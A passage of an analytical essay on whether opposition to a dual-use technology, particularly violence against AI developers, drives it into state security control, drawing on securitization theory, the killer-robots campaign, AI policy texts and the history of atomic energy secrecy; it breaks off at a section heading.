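# When public opposition pushes a dual-use technology into state security control

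## The argument that opposition drives a technology into state security control

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Nuclear fission is used in power stations and bombs, and the encryption that protects bank transfers also hides military orders. Governments therefore care who develops such technologies and who may learn about them. In some cases they have imposed security control, either by handing control to military, intelligence or policing bodies or by applying rules written for those bodies. According to the backlash argument, opponents of a technology can bring about security control by opposing it, and the public then loses much of its power to watch and restrain the work.

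People who want artificial intelligence slowed or regulated make this argument to one another, mostly as a warning against violence. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* sets it out at length on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI publish. The post was online by March 2026, some weeks before the attack on the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It lists eighteen reasons why violence against AI developers would raise the risk of human extinction. Many concern practical weakness or bad publicity, but three describe how control over AI would change hands.

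The first is securitization, in which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. According to the post, violence would probably turn AI safety "from a policy debate to a security threat", and decisions could then move from open forums to classified settings where defense agencies dominate. The second is a loss of transparency. AI companies would cite security as grounds to classify research, cancel outside audits and end whistleblower protections, and employees who spoke up might face criminal charges. The third is a change in leadership. A crisis favors leaders who are comfortable with secrecy, confrontation and quick decisions, and pushes aside the cautious, deliberative people whom the opponents would have wanted in charge. The post adds that leaders who feared for their lives would rush to deploy AI, hoping that a technological lead would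 keep them safe.

After the April attack, one campaigner against AI risk made much the same argument, saying that terrorism would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. The campaigner said it would also securitize AI, which would make public oversight and international cooperation much harder.

People who want the state to restrict AI can also fear the state taking control of it, because they distinguish between kinds of state action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of an international halt to advanced AI, separates two "shapes of violence" in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*: the predictable force used to enforce a law, and unlawful violence. He wants AI restricted by the former. Many who make the backlash argument would welcome a public statute that forbids certain AI systems and is enforced by courts and inspectors,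 even though this is a strong form of state control. They fear a classified program that builds the same systems faster.

The backlash argument is a claim about causes, and even if it turns out to be false, violence is no more acceptable. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the attack on Altman immoral and ineffective, and added that it would be immoral even if it worked.

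This causal argument has had little testing. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* hedges most of its predictions with "likely" or "could" and offers no historical case for them. A commenter complained that posts on this subject are hard to correct because people who favor terrorism are unlikely to point out the mistakes, so the weak points spread along with the good ones. The author agreed, and had asked two AI systems to look for errors. One suggested building the best case for the other side, but the author declined for fear that readers would take it out of context. That was a sensible precaution, but it left the argument untested against a strong opposing case.

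### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Opposition or threats make security agencies treat the matter as theirs.
2. The people whose consent the agencies need accept this.
3. The response reaches the technology itself, and not only the people who threaten it.
4. The state would not have taken this control anyway.
5. The resulting control weakens oversight.

The argument is weaker than it sounds because its conclusion, that opposition brings a technology under security control and so weakens oversight, follows only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A warning can still be worth heeding at those odds if the outcome is bad enough. But it is then a warning about a risk, whereas the LessWrong post presents an analysis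 of how violence "would catastrophically backfire".

The post gives the premises very uneven support. It mostly takes for granted that security agencies would step in (premise 1), which is hardly in doubt for violence, since protecting people from attack is part of their job. It offers less support for consent (premise 2). The closest it comes is predicting that politicians and regulators would avoid anyone linked to a violent movement, cancelling meetings and turning down briefings. Fewer people would then be present to object when an agency asked for new powers, but this would not show that legislators or voters had agreed to those powers.

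The argument has a gap at premise 3. According to the post, "AI safety", meaning the debate and the movement around it, will become a security threat, but the next sentence is about decisions over AI. A government can treat a movement as dangerous without touching the technology that the movement dislikes. Several of the post's other predictions, including surveillance, asset seizures, and payment companies refusing to serve safety organizations, affect only the opponents. These measures would seriously harm civil liberties, but they would leave the AI laboratories under the same owners and the same laws.

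Premise 4 is about what would have happened otherwise, and the post's own argument weakens it. To explain why violence could not stop AI, the post points out that governments already see the technology as a national security necessity and that states "view AI supremacy as existential". A government that already takes that view has a reason for security control that does not depend on protesters or attackers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of such control is 70 percent without any violent opposition and 75 percent with it. Violence then adds five percentage points, and calling it the cause would be misleading. The two claims can be reconciled if violence changes the timing or form of state control, which is a more modest and more plausible claim than the original. An attack might bring secrecy rules forward by some years, or lead a government to run its own program instead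 of licensing private companies.

### Three forms of security control

Security control takes at least three forms, and a technology can fall under one without the others. Writers on the subject often use "militarized", "nationalized" and "locked down" as though they all described one event.

*Classification* is a government's legal restriction on who may know or publish something, backed by criminal penalties. The LessWrong post predicts that AI laboratories would "classify research", but a private company in the United States has no power to do this. It can keep its work confidential as a trade secret and sue an employee who breaks a contract. Classification can also cover work that the government had no part in. Under American law, Restricted Data includes the design of nuclear weapons no matter who worked it out, which is why people call such information "born classified".

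*Militarization* means placing a technology under military command or directing it mainly to military ends. One can happen without the other, since a civilian body may spend most of its budget on weapons.

*Centralization* means concentrating development, or the permission to develop, in the state or in very few organizations. Control may be civilian, or even private if a government lets two or three companies continue and shuts out the rest.

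The US Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb program, shows that militarization, centralization and classification don't always occur together. Civilians ran the commission, but it was highly centralized, since the government owned the fissile material and the main plants that produced it, and much of its work was secret. Whether it was militarized depends on which half of the definition one uses, because its civilian commissioners were responsible for producing the country's nuclear weapons. NASA is also civilian and centralized, but it has been largely open, publishing its scientific results and allowing its astronauts' launches to be televised. The American military operates the GPS satellites but publishes the information manufacturers need to build civilian receivers. A secrecy order on a private inventor's patent application is classification without military command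 or a central program.

A prediction that AI will come "under state control" leaves most of the important questions open. An AI agency modeled on NASA and one modeled on the Atomic Energy Commission would both be centralized and civilian, but outside scientists would have a quite different relationship with each. The legal ban that Yudkowsky and others want would also centralize power, since the state would decide what is permitted. Anyone who thinks centralization itself is the harm therefore has an argument against the ban too.

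### What counts as oversight

Oversight here means that people outside a project can see the work, judge it without depending on the people who do it, stop it, and hold someone to account if it goes wrong.

A project may be subject to some kinds of outside check and not others, and using a single word for access to information, the expertise to judge it, the power to stop a project, and answerability to the public hides these differences. Members of a legislative committee with security clearances may see a great deal but be unable to judge it if every expert they can consult works for the agency they are supposed to check. A journalist can understand what a company is building but have no power to stop it. An agency head whom the president can dismiss is answerable to the president, but not to the public if the public never learns what the agency head did.

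The LessWrong post's predictions mainly concern the first two questions. Secret research reduces what outsiders can see, and without external audits nobody independent is left to judge. Silencing whistleblowers damages both visibility and independent judgment, because employees are often the only people who know that an official account is wrong. The post is less clear about the power to stop a project, which security control might increase. A government that runs or licenses a program can order it to halt, which it cannot easily do with an independent company. But the post's point about leadership is a reason to doubt that it would, since officials promoted in a crisis for speed and secrecy are unlikely to call a stop.

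Premise 5 also involves a comparison, because security control weakens oversight only if it leaves outsiders less able to scrutinize AI development than they were before. Private companies develop the most advanced AI systems and already decide much of what outsiders learn about their work. Classification would take away less than the word suggests if the companies had told outsiders little, but it could take away a lot if they had let in independent testers and tolerated public criticism from their own staff.

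### Four sources of pressure

The warning in *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* is about violence. Looser versions extend it to anger, protest or public opposition in general, and then use evidence about one kind of pressure to support claims about another. Four kinds of pressure need to be considered separately.

Expert dissenters understand the technology and often helped to build it. They include physicists who lobby against military control of their field and mathematicians who publish work that an intelligence agency would prefer to keep secret. They are few, but officials need their skills and find it hard to dismiss them as ignorant. Mass protest depends on numbers and works through elections, courts, local permits and the cost of delay. Democratic governments have established ways of responding to it without involving security agencies. Threats and sabotage are crimes against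 people or property, and the police respond to them whatever the motive. Outside shocks, such as a rival state's sudden technical success or an attack by someone who has no objection to the technology, are not opposition.

The comparison should include those outside shocks because of premise 4. If governments have taken technologies under security control after a shock without a protest movement, then opposition is not necessary for that result, and where both were present it is hard to tell which one caused it. A technology that stayed in civilian, public hands despite years of fierce protest is just as useful to the comparison, because it counts against the broad version of the argument, though not against the narrow one about violence.

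The lines between these kinds are open to dispute. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that even a hunger strike is "borderline violent", since a death would make AI developers feel guilty and they would take it as a personal attack. Another replied that people who warn of extinction already accuse those developers of threatening everyone's lives, so the guilt is there in any case. Hunger strikes usually count as peaceful protest, but an official who shared the first commenter's view could classify one as a threat. Premise 1 would then apply to conduct that the protesters considered harmless to others.

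### The objection from the violent fringe

J Thomas Moros, a software developer, raised the main objection to the argument in the comments on the post. He agreed that violence deserved condemnation but doubted that the state's advantage in force would be very effective against small, scattered groups. More relevantly, he questioned the assumption that violence would hurt everyone who shares the attackers' worries, because he expected any violence to come from a separate faction that set itself apart from the mainstream. He gave the example of environmentalism, whose fringe "ecoterrorist" and "deep green" movements have, in his view, had little effect on mainstream climate activism.

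The comparison is fair, but it supports less than Moros concludes from it. Mainstream environmental groups survived and kept their access to legislatures and the press. But a few attacks, nearly all on property, established the word "ecoterrorist", which opponents could apply to people who had never damaged anything. Environmentalism is old and large enough to withstand that association. The movement to slow AI is young and far smaller, and its few organizations are much easier to confuse with one another.

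The aftermath of the attack on Altman's home partly supports this. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan called the attack the predictable endpoint of an ideology, described the suspect as a member of the protest group PauseAI, and wrote as though the allegations were already proved. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described a much weaker connection. The suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages there. Within five days of the attack, Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported in *Fortune* on the questions that such groups now faced. Moros expected a violent person to stand visibly apart from the mainstream, but PauseAI was still accused, even though it rejects violence and said so at once.

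Damage to a reputation falls far short of security control. Tan's complaint was about activists and the people who fund and publicize them, and agreeing with all of it would give a reader no reason to want AI research classified or put under the Pentagon. A second version of the objection, which Moros did not spell out, is harder to answer. A state that faces a violent fringe can arrest and try the people responsible under ordinary criminal law, post guards at the buildings, and leave the technology to whichever civilian bodies had it before. Premise 3 holds only if something leads the state to extend its response from the attackers to the technology they attacked, and stigma alone does not do that.

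The backlash could come through the companies. Staff who feel hunted may close ranks, and according to the post, they would come to see safety advocates as enemies and colleagues with doubts as security risks. Executives might then shut out critics and auditors without any official asking them to. Outsiders would be less able to see and judge the companies' work, which is the harm that the backlash argument warns of, but the state would not have taken control. Such a case would show that violence damages oversight, but not that it brings a technology under security control.

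## How an issue becomes a security matter: securitization theory

Campaigners who warn that violence would "securitize" AI are using a term from international relations. Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, coined it in 1989 and developed the idea in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). He then built a full theory around it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, his colleagues at a Copenhagen peace research institute, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The theory concerns how people come to handle an issue as a security matter, so it bears most directly on the first three premises of the backlash argument: that security agencies step in, that they get the consent they need, and that the response reaches the technology.

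### The Copenhagen account

The theory starts from the philosophy of language, where J. L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s that some sentences do things instead of describing them. A person who writes "I bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will is giving the watch away. Wæver thinks that "security" works the same way. By calling something a security problem, a state representative claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it. The theory leaves open whether the problem is really that dangerous.

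The 1998 version of the theory has five parts, which Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* illustrates with the Covid-19 pandemic. A speaker with some authority (Emmanuel Macron, in March 2020) names a threat (the virus) to a referent object, which is whatever needs protection (the French nation). He asks an audience (the citizens) to accept exceptional measures, such as a lockdown. The speech alone is only a securitizing move, which the audience may reject. Securitization follows if the audience accepts both the description of the threat and the measures.

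Most political issues never become security matters. Anger about the electricity that data centers use, for example, can keep AI in the newspapers and the legislature for years without making it one. Wæver takes his strict criterion for a security threat from the logic of war. The threat must be one that could undercut the political order itself, making every other question irrelevant if the state fails to deal with it first.

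Wæver also warns people who want radical change that pressing it on a ruling elite is like playing a game in which "one's opponent can change the rules at any time". This is close to the backlash argument. But his clearest illustration comes from Communist Eastern Europe, where officials tied public order to the survival of the regime and had no voters to persuade. A democratic government has to persuade more people, and much of the later work on the theory is about who those people are.

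### Audiences and routines

Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that the original account treated securitization as too mechanical, as though the right words from the right person were enough. In his version, the audience takes an active part, and the outcome depends on the circumstances and each side's power.

Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, distinguished two audiences, the general public and parliament, in the British government's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He concluded that the public can give "moral" support to the idea that something is a security issue, but that parliament's "formal" support for the extraordinary means matters more. He therefore separated a stage of identification, when people agree that there is a threat, from a stage of mobilization, when someone with the authority to do so approves the response. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) add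 that an audience can be essential either because the state's rules require its consent or because the politicians involved believe they need it.

This makes the second premise of the backlash argument easier to test. Polls showing public alarm after an attack on an AI laboratory would be evidence only of identification. A new power to classify private AI research would need a vote in Congress, which is much harder to get. However, a legislature may have consented long before. For example, officials can impose secrecy orders on patent applications under a 1951 law without first having to raise new alarm.

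Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans go further and explain securitization without a dramatic speech. In *European non-traditional security theory*, Croft names them as the promoters of "insecuritization" theory. Bigo argues that security professionals such as police officers, border guards and risk assessors define threats through their daily work of collecting data, building profiles and deciding which categories of people or goods deserve attention. They also have an interest in defining threats, because their agencies stay relevant by having insecurity to manage.

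Export control shows that securitization can be undramatic. *Security-defence nexus in flux* (2023), a study of the Netherlands, argues that labeling a technology "dual-use" already securitizes it, because the label brings licensing rules. The European Union keeps a list of such items in ten categories, and member states may add others on grounds of public security. The label can also have the opposite effect, when officials reclassify a purely military item as dual-use and civilians gain access to it.

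Rita Floyd's 2016 revision of securitization theory fits cases like this. She counts a securitization as successful when someone identifies a threat, the relevant agent changes its behavior, and the agent justifies the change by citing the threat, even if no emergency powers are used. In *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, she observes that few securitizations today consist of an executive deciding alone that there is an emergency and how to respond. Her definition is more realistic than the original but also much broader, covering both an export license and wartime censorship.

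The routine version of securitization makes the backlash argument's fourth premise, that the state would not have taken security control of AI without public opposition, harder to defend. If officials can take that control through licenses, procurement contracts and staff vetting, they do not need a crisis or protesters to do it.

### Desecuritization

Desecuritization is the return of an issue from exceptional handling to ordinary politics. Wæver and his colleagues preferred it as a long-term aim because they thought securitization damages democracy and encourages escalation. Once an issue counts as a matter of survival, people who question the measures look irresponsible or disloyal, and officials have less reason to answer them. A desecuritized issue can still be strictly regulated, since legislatures routinely restrict dangerous products through ordinary legislation.

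Wæver takes his main example from the détente of the 1970s. The Communist governments of Eastern Europe treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat, and this gave them a pretext for repression. West German politicians concluded that they should make those governments feel safer, so that the regimes would have fewer excuses for emergency measures and might tolerate more open political struggle. Wæver calls this turning threats into challenges, a phrase he borrows from Egbert Jahn. He gives the policy only part of the credit for 1989, when the appeal to security stopped working even among the ruling elites.

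The literature on health comes closest to the argument's fifth premise, that security control weakens oversight. In Baele and Thomson's summary of his work on HIV/AIDS, Stefan Elbe accepts that calling the epidemic a security issue attracts money and political attention. But he warns that it also shifts the response from civil society to military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override patients' civil liberties, and favors national responses over international cooperation. This does not always happen on a large scale. When Barack Obama declared Ebola a national security priority in 2014, he sent a general to run a command center in Liberia, but the general's orders were to support the civilian effort, and medical research on Ebola did not become secret.

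Some theorists think Wæver was too negative about securitization. Floyd has proposed three conditions under which it would be morally right: there must be a real existential threat, the referent object must be morally worth protecting, and the response must suit the threat. All three must hold, so a real danger doesn't justify every measure a government takes in its name. Someone who believes that AI threatens human survival could accept the first two conditions and still reject a secret program to build it faster.

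### The technology, its critics, or an attacker

Analysts who use securitization theory identify what the speaker is calling a threat, which helps with the gap in the backlash argument's third premise. Suppose someone who believes advanced AI will kill everyone threatens an AI laboratory, and the police take the threat seriously.

The local police chief will probably say that the attacker is the danger and that the staff and building need protection. The response is then an investigation, an arrest, guards at the door and perhaps stricter rules for visitors. The police need a warrant from a judge and money from the city, neither of which is exceptional. This is hardly securitization by the Copenhagen definition, and the research goes on as before.

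A domestic intelligence agency might say that the critics are the danger, because the attacker got these beliefs from a movement that could produce more attackers. On this view, public order or the AI industry as a whole needs protection. The agency might class critics of AI as extremists, watch their organizations and look into their donors. Here too the research continues, but oversight weakens, because critics are among the outsiders who follow the companies' work and dispute their claims.

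A national security adviser might say that the technology is the danger. If an amateur could get close to the laboratory, so could a foreign spy, and a stolen AI system could do great harm. In this view, the nation is what needs protection, and the government responds by controlling the research through classification, vetting of scientists or a government program. Unless existing law already allows these measures, the adviser needs formal approval from the legislature, and the company's executives may lobby against it.

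The adviser's reasoning is also ambiguous, because officials with opposite aims would both call AI a security matter. An official who thinks AI is dangerous in anyone's hands has a reason to stop the work, while one who thinks it is dangerous in a rival's hands and valuable in the country's own has a reason to hide the work and speed it up.

An attack on a laboratory easily leads to the police chief's response. For that response to extend to control of the technology, somebody has to make another securitizing move, and an audience has to accept it. Physical protection can bring a little of that control by itself, for example if new visitor rules keep out independent testers.

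### When activists sound the alarm

Many of the campaigners who warn that violence would securitize AI also say publicly that AI could kill everyone. In securitization theory, that claim is a securitizing move, even when made peacefully, because it names an existential threat and a referent object, humanity. It usually comes with a demand for urgent and unusual measures. Both pressure groups and governments can make such moves, but pressure groups don't control what happens next, because the state has most of the means to respond.

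Wæver raised this problem about the environment in 1995. Activists had begun to speak of "environmental security" because, as Buzan recognized, the word "security" signals danger and priority and mobilizes people. Wæver advised against using it because security policy developed around conflicts between opponents, and polluters are not trying to defeat a country. He also cited Richard Moss, who feared that the word would lead people to expect the state to defend them from environmental problems.

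AI fits the traditional idea of security better than pollution does because American officials can point to China as a rival, and Chinese officials can point to the United States. Officials may therefore find it easier to present AI as a security issue, and they may present it as a rivalry between states, which is the framing campaigners like least.

People who warn of a danger can fairly argue that, if the danger is real, keeping quiet about it also does harm. They can at least say which measures they want, but an official who accepts the warning can still ignore the recommendation.

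A campaign against autonomous weapons shows another way alarm can fail. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, studied the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which went public in 2013 and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. Almost two hundred organizations joined the campaign, and more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates supported it. Some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter for a ban in 2015, and dozens of states called for one. Yet after a decade there was no treaty, although earlier campaigns had won bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers in much less time.

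Solovyeva and Hynek blame what they call over-securitization, meaning that activists made the problem look more urgent than it would in a debate among experts. They describe two mechanisms, hybridization and grafting. In hybridization, scientists, companies, officials and governments joined in, each with its own account of the danger, so the message lost its consistency and the line between expert and activist faded. In grafting, supporters linked autonomous weapons to existing fears, including those of weapons of mass destruction and the film *The Terminator*. These images attracted attention, but they described machines that did not exist, so states developing real systems could say that the criticism did not apply to those systems. In 2018 Russia proposed defining fully autonomous weapons as those that operate "without any participation of an operator", which excludes almost any system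 an army would want to buy.

The study is an interpretation of selected statements and images, so it can't show that a more sober campaign would have succeeded. A simpler explanation for the campaign's failure is that the leading military powers wanted these weapons, but this is incomplete, since the 1997 landmine treaty went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. More relevant to the backlash argument, Solovyeva and Hynek do not report that ten years of frightening language, which failed to win a ban, caused governments to take the technology over. The states that wanted such weapons mostly carried on developing them.

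Nathan Sears, a political scientist, asked why great powers so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. In *Existential security* (2020), he proposed a security policy with the survival of humankind as its referent object, the thing to be protected. An attempt to persuade states to treat an issue this way is called macrosecuritization, because the referent object is larger than any state. In his dissertation on why such attempts fail, Sears compared the effort to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014, according to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

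In each case, governments hear two competing accounts of the danger. In one, humanity faces a common threat and states should restrain themselves together; in the other, the threat is a rival and the nation needs the technology first. Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, how much influence the people promoting each account had at home, and what political leaders themselves believed. The common effort fails when leaders fear "the Other" more than the existential threat.

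Activists have a modest role in Sears's theory. They compete with generals, companies and intelligence officials to persuade the government, and violence would presumably reduce their influence. But the balance of power and leaders' beliefs are mostly outside their control. On this view, rivalry between states can bring AI under national security control even if every campaigner behaves impeccably. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was an enthusiast for the technology's power rather than a protester, and his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to stay ahead of China. *Against Aschenbrenner* likewise argues that by presenting AI as a matter of national security, he made cooperation on the common danger less likely.

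Three cases are few for a theory with three variables, and the AI case had not ended when Sears wrote. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a reply to Sears's 2020 article, also question the goal, asking whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. A body strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt to AI would need oversight. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, notes that the two kinds of security are often intertwined in nuclear politics. A government can sincerely claim to protect humanity by staying ahead of its enemies.

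### One vocabulary, three sets of institutions

Governments that describe AI risk in similar terms have built quite different institutions. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure this in official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China dating from 2023 to 2025. The texts included the EU's AI Act, US Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

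They turned each collection into a network of terms, with links between terms that appear close together, within a span of 15 words. To find out what "safety" means in each place, they calculated how strongly other terms attach to it:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of text windows that contain term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also calculated how many links each term has (degree centrality) and how well connected its neighbors are (eigenvector centrality).

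| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbors | conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451) | education (0.437), employment and finance (0.401 each) | generative synthesis (0.484), labelling (0.460) |
| Term most strongly tied to "safety" | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

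Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name. The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before it goes on the market, much like a medical device. The United States treats it as a system that engineers and separate sectors should make perform better. China treats it as part of the infrastructure of social order and pays special attention to what it generates. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, while English has a word for each, and Britain switched from one to the other in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

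The European result is the firmest, and the American one is much weaker than it looks in the table. "Robustness" and "reliability", the two terms most strongly tied to "safety" in the American texts, each have a count of 15. With a span of 15 words, a term that occurs once falls into 15 windows, so each of them seems to have occurred only once. President Trump also revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so part of the American material describes a policy that is no longer in force. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts show how governments mean to govern, which may differ from what officials do.

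The texts are also a weak test of securitization, since "risk" and "safety" are ordinary regulatory words and most of the rules went through normal procedures. The study does support the limited conclusion that a shared language of danger does not determine the choice of institution. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar view by distinguishing several logics of securitization that lead to divergent, sometimes contradictory policies. It recommends managing risks rather than identifying threats.

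### Can the theory predict anything?

Securitization theory is better at describing events afterwards than at forecasting them. If exceptional measures follow a speech, the theorist says that the audience accepted the move, and if they don't, that the move failed. Without separate evidence of what the audience thought, this explanation can't be shown to be wrong. The theory includes conditions that favor success, such as a speaker with authority, but no measure of how much of each is enough.

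Securitization theory's record supports this doubt. Wæver admits that the collapse of 1989 surprised him. Earlier that year he had written that speech acts are interesting partly because they can fail, yet he did not conclude that the appeal to security might soon fail in Eastern Europe. Scholars have studied migration to Europe since the 1990s and still disagree about whether governments have securitized it. Baele and Thomson report that researchers in the field seldom explain how they chose the speeches they analyze, which makes it easy to select speeches that confirm what they expect.

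*Security-defence nexus in flux* made one of the few explicit predictions about technology, that defense ministries would want strict export controls and companies would want looser ones. The prediction did badly. Companies were not campaigning against the controls. They mainly wanted the same rules across the EU, so that competitors in other member states would have no advantage. The evidence was thin (a workshop, interviews with 11 companies and a survey with 19 answers), but it is a reason not to guess who will favor security control from their apparent interests. AI companies might resist classification because they would lose customers, or welcome it because it would keep out competitors and critics.

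The theory can still make the backlash argument easier to check. If opposition brought a technology under security control, there should be records that officials named the opposition as a threat, that a body approved new measures, and that these measures applied to the technology. Floyd's 2016 criterion requires much the same evidence. But the justification officials give may not be their real reason. A government that already wanted to control a technology may use an attack as a pretext, and its speeches would then look just like those of a government that acted because of the attack. Telling the two apart requires knowing what officials had planned before the attack.

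## Dissent by scientists: atomic energy and cryptography

American scientists have twice fought their own government over who should control a dual-use technology. In 1945, physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb opposed a plan that would have kept atomic energy under strong military influence in peacetime. From 1977, computer scientists and mathematicians resisted attempts by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, to restrict research on encryption. In both cases the state already had control, or was seeking it, before the scientists objected. Yet the dispute over atomic energy led to a law that made most knowledge of the subject secret, while strong encryption is now built into ordinary phones.

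### Atomic energy began in secret

Physicists imposed the first restrictions themselves. From February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, tried to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their results on uranium fission so that Nazi Germany could not use them. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* that the attempt failed that year, but that in June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them. Officials had little to do with it, and at a government meeting on uranium that April an admiral had suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary.

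This secrecy may have affected the war. One paper the physicists withheld reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurements incorrectly and ignored graphite from then on. They never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water.

The Army took over the American project in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, let people know only what their own jobs required. The civilian scientists who led the government's defense research had adopted this rule in 1940 to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Scientists inside the project had no effective way to object. When Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman in July 1945 over the use of the bomb against Japan, the petition went through Army channels and never reached him.

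The war had put atomic energy under secret, centralized military control by the time the public learned of the bomb in August 1945. Protest played no part in this, because hardly anyone outside the project knew there was anything to protest.

### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

Congress then had to decide who would run atomic energy in peacetime. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It proposed a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit. Anyone who broke its security rules faced up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. May's committee heard the bill's main supporters in a single day and prepared to send it to the full House.

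According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable. Many of their colleagues at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories did not. They had tolerated military control during the war but wanted to exchange results freely again. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. Instead they formed associations, testified before committees and lobbied members of Congress. According to the American Physical Society, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held the bill up in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November.

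On December 20 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, with full-time civilian commissioners and a promise to spread scientific information. Groves objected to its weak security provisions, the military's small role and civilian custody of the weapons.

The physicists opposed militarization and classification, but most of them accepted centralization. Neither side in the dispute proposed to leave atomic energy in private hands, and McMahon's bill would have given the government a monopoly on fissionable material.

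### What the spy scandal added

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents about a Soviet spy network. The news became public in February 1946. The hearings on McMahon's bill ended the same month, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. In March British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the atomic project in Canada and passed information to Soviet intelligence.

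That month Vandenberg, who had helped to stop the May–Johnson bill, proposed a military board with a say in any atomic matter that the board thought affected national defense. Scientists and their allies protested again, and the Senate committee limited the board's role to military applications. In the final law the board became the Military Liaison Committee, which could take its objections to the secretaries of war and the navy, and through them to the president. The House wanted one military representative on the commission itself but, Time reported, backed down in conference with the Senate.

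The section on information changed more. McMahon's draft called it "Dissemination of Information" and tried to leave basic science free while restricting related technical knowledge. It became "Control of Information" in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Truman signed on August 1. The Act put nearly all information about atomic weapons, fissionable material and atomic power into a single category called restricted data. It allowed the death penalty, if the jury recommended it, for anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States.

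| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Part-time; officers could serve | Full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Formal military role | Possible seats on the commission | Very small | Liaison committee with a route to the president |
| Information | Security rules backed by prison terms | Basic science free, technical information restricted | Nearly all atomic energy information restricted |

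The campaign won a civilian commission and kept it through a spy scare, but it lost on secrecy. The scandal was only part of the reason. Quist finds that Congress already thought the Espionage Act of 1917 too weak to protect atomic information, and that the spy news reinforced this worry. Legislators had also struggled to separate basic science from technical information. They might well have passed a strict secrecy section even if Gouzenko had not defected, though perhaps a less severe one.

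Nunn May's case is this period's best evidence for the backlash argument. He was a dissenter of a kind, since he said he had acted for the safety of mankind. His secret lawbreaking contributed to a harsher law, whereas his colleagues had won concessions by lobbying openly. But he was working for a rival state's intelligence service, and Congress would also have been alarmed by a spy who did it for money.

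### Restricted data and the loosening of 1954

Ordinary classified information becomes secret when an authorized official decides it should be, but anything that fits the definition of restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The government can change that status only by releasing the information. In principle, even a physicist working alone at home could have an idea that it would be a crime to share.

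Quist quotes two early commentators who compared Congress to a tribe that owns a fearful image of the god of war and builds a temple to stop anyone from stealing or copying it. The comparison is partly unfair because there really were spies, but the Atomic Energy Commission also kept secrets that had little to do with the bomb's design, including experiments that exposed people to radiation.

In 1954 Congress rewrote the law to let private companies build and own reactors under license, although the government owned the fuel until 1964. Companies could also apply for access to restricted data, and the United States could share more of it with allies. The commission could move some information on the military use of weapons into a new category, "formerly restricted data". Despite the name, this information stays classified, but the Pentagon can handle it under the same rules as its other secrets.

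Protest had little to do with this. The United States no longer had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. American companies also wanted to sell reactors, and President Eisenhower had proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953.

In the same summer, while the state was loosening its control of atomic energy, the commission punished the technology's most famous critic, Oppenheimer, by taking away his security clearance. The charges against him included his opposition to a crash program for the hydrogen bomb.

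### The *Progressive* case

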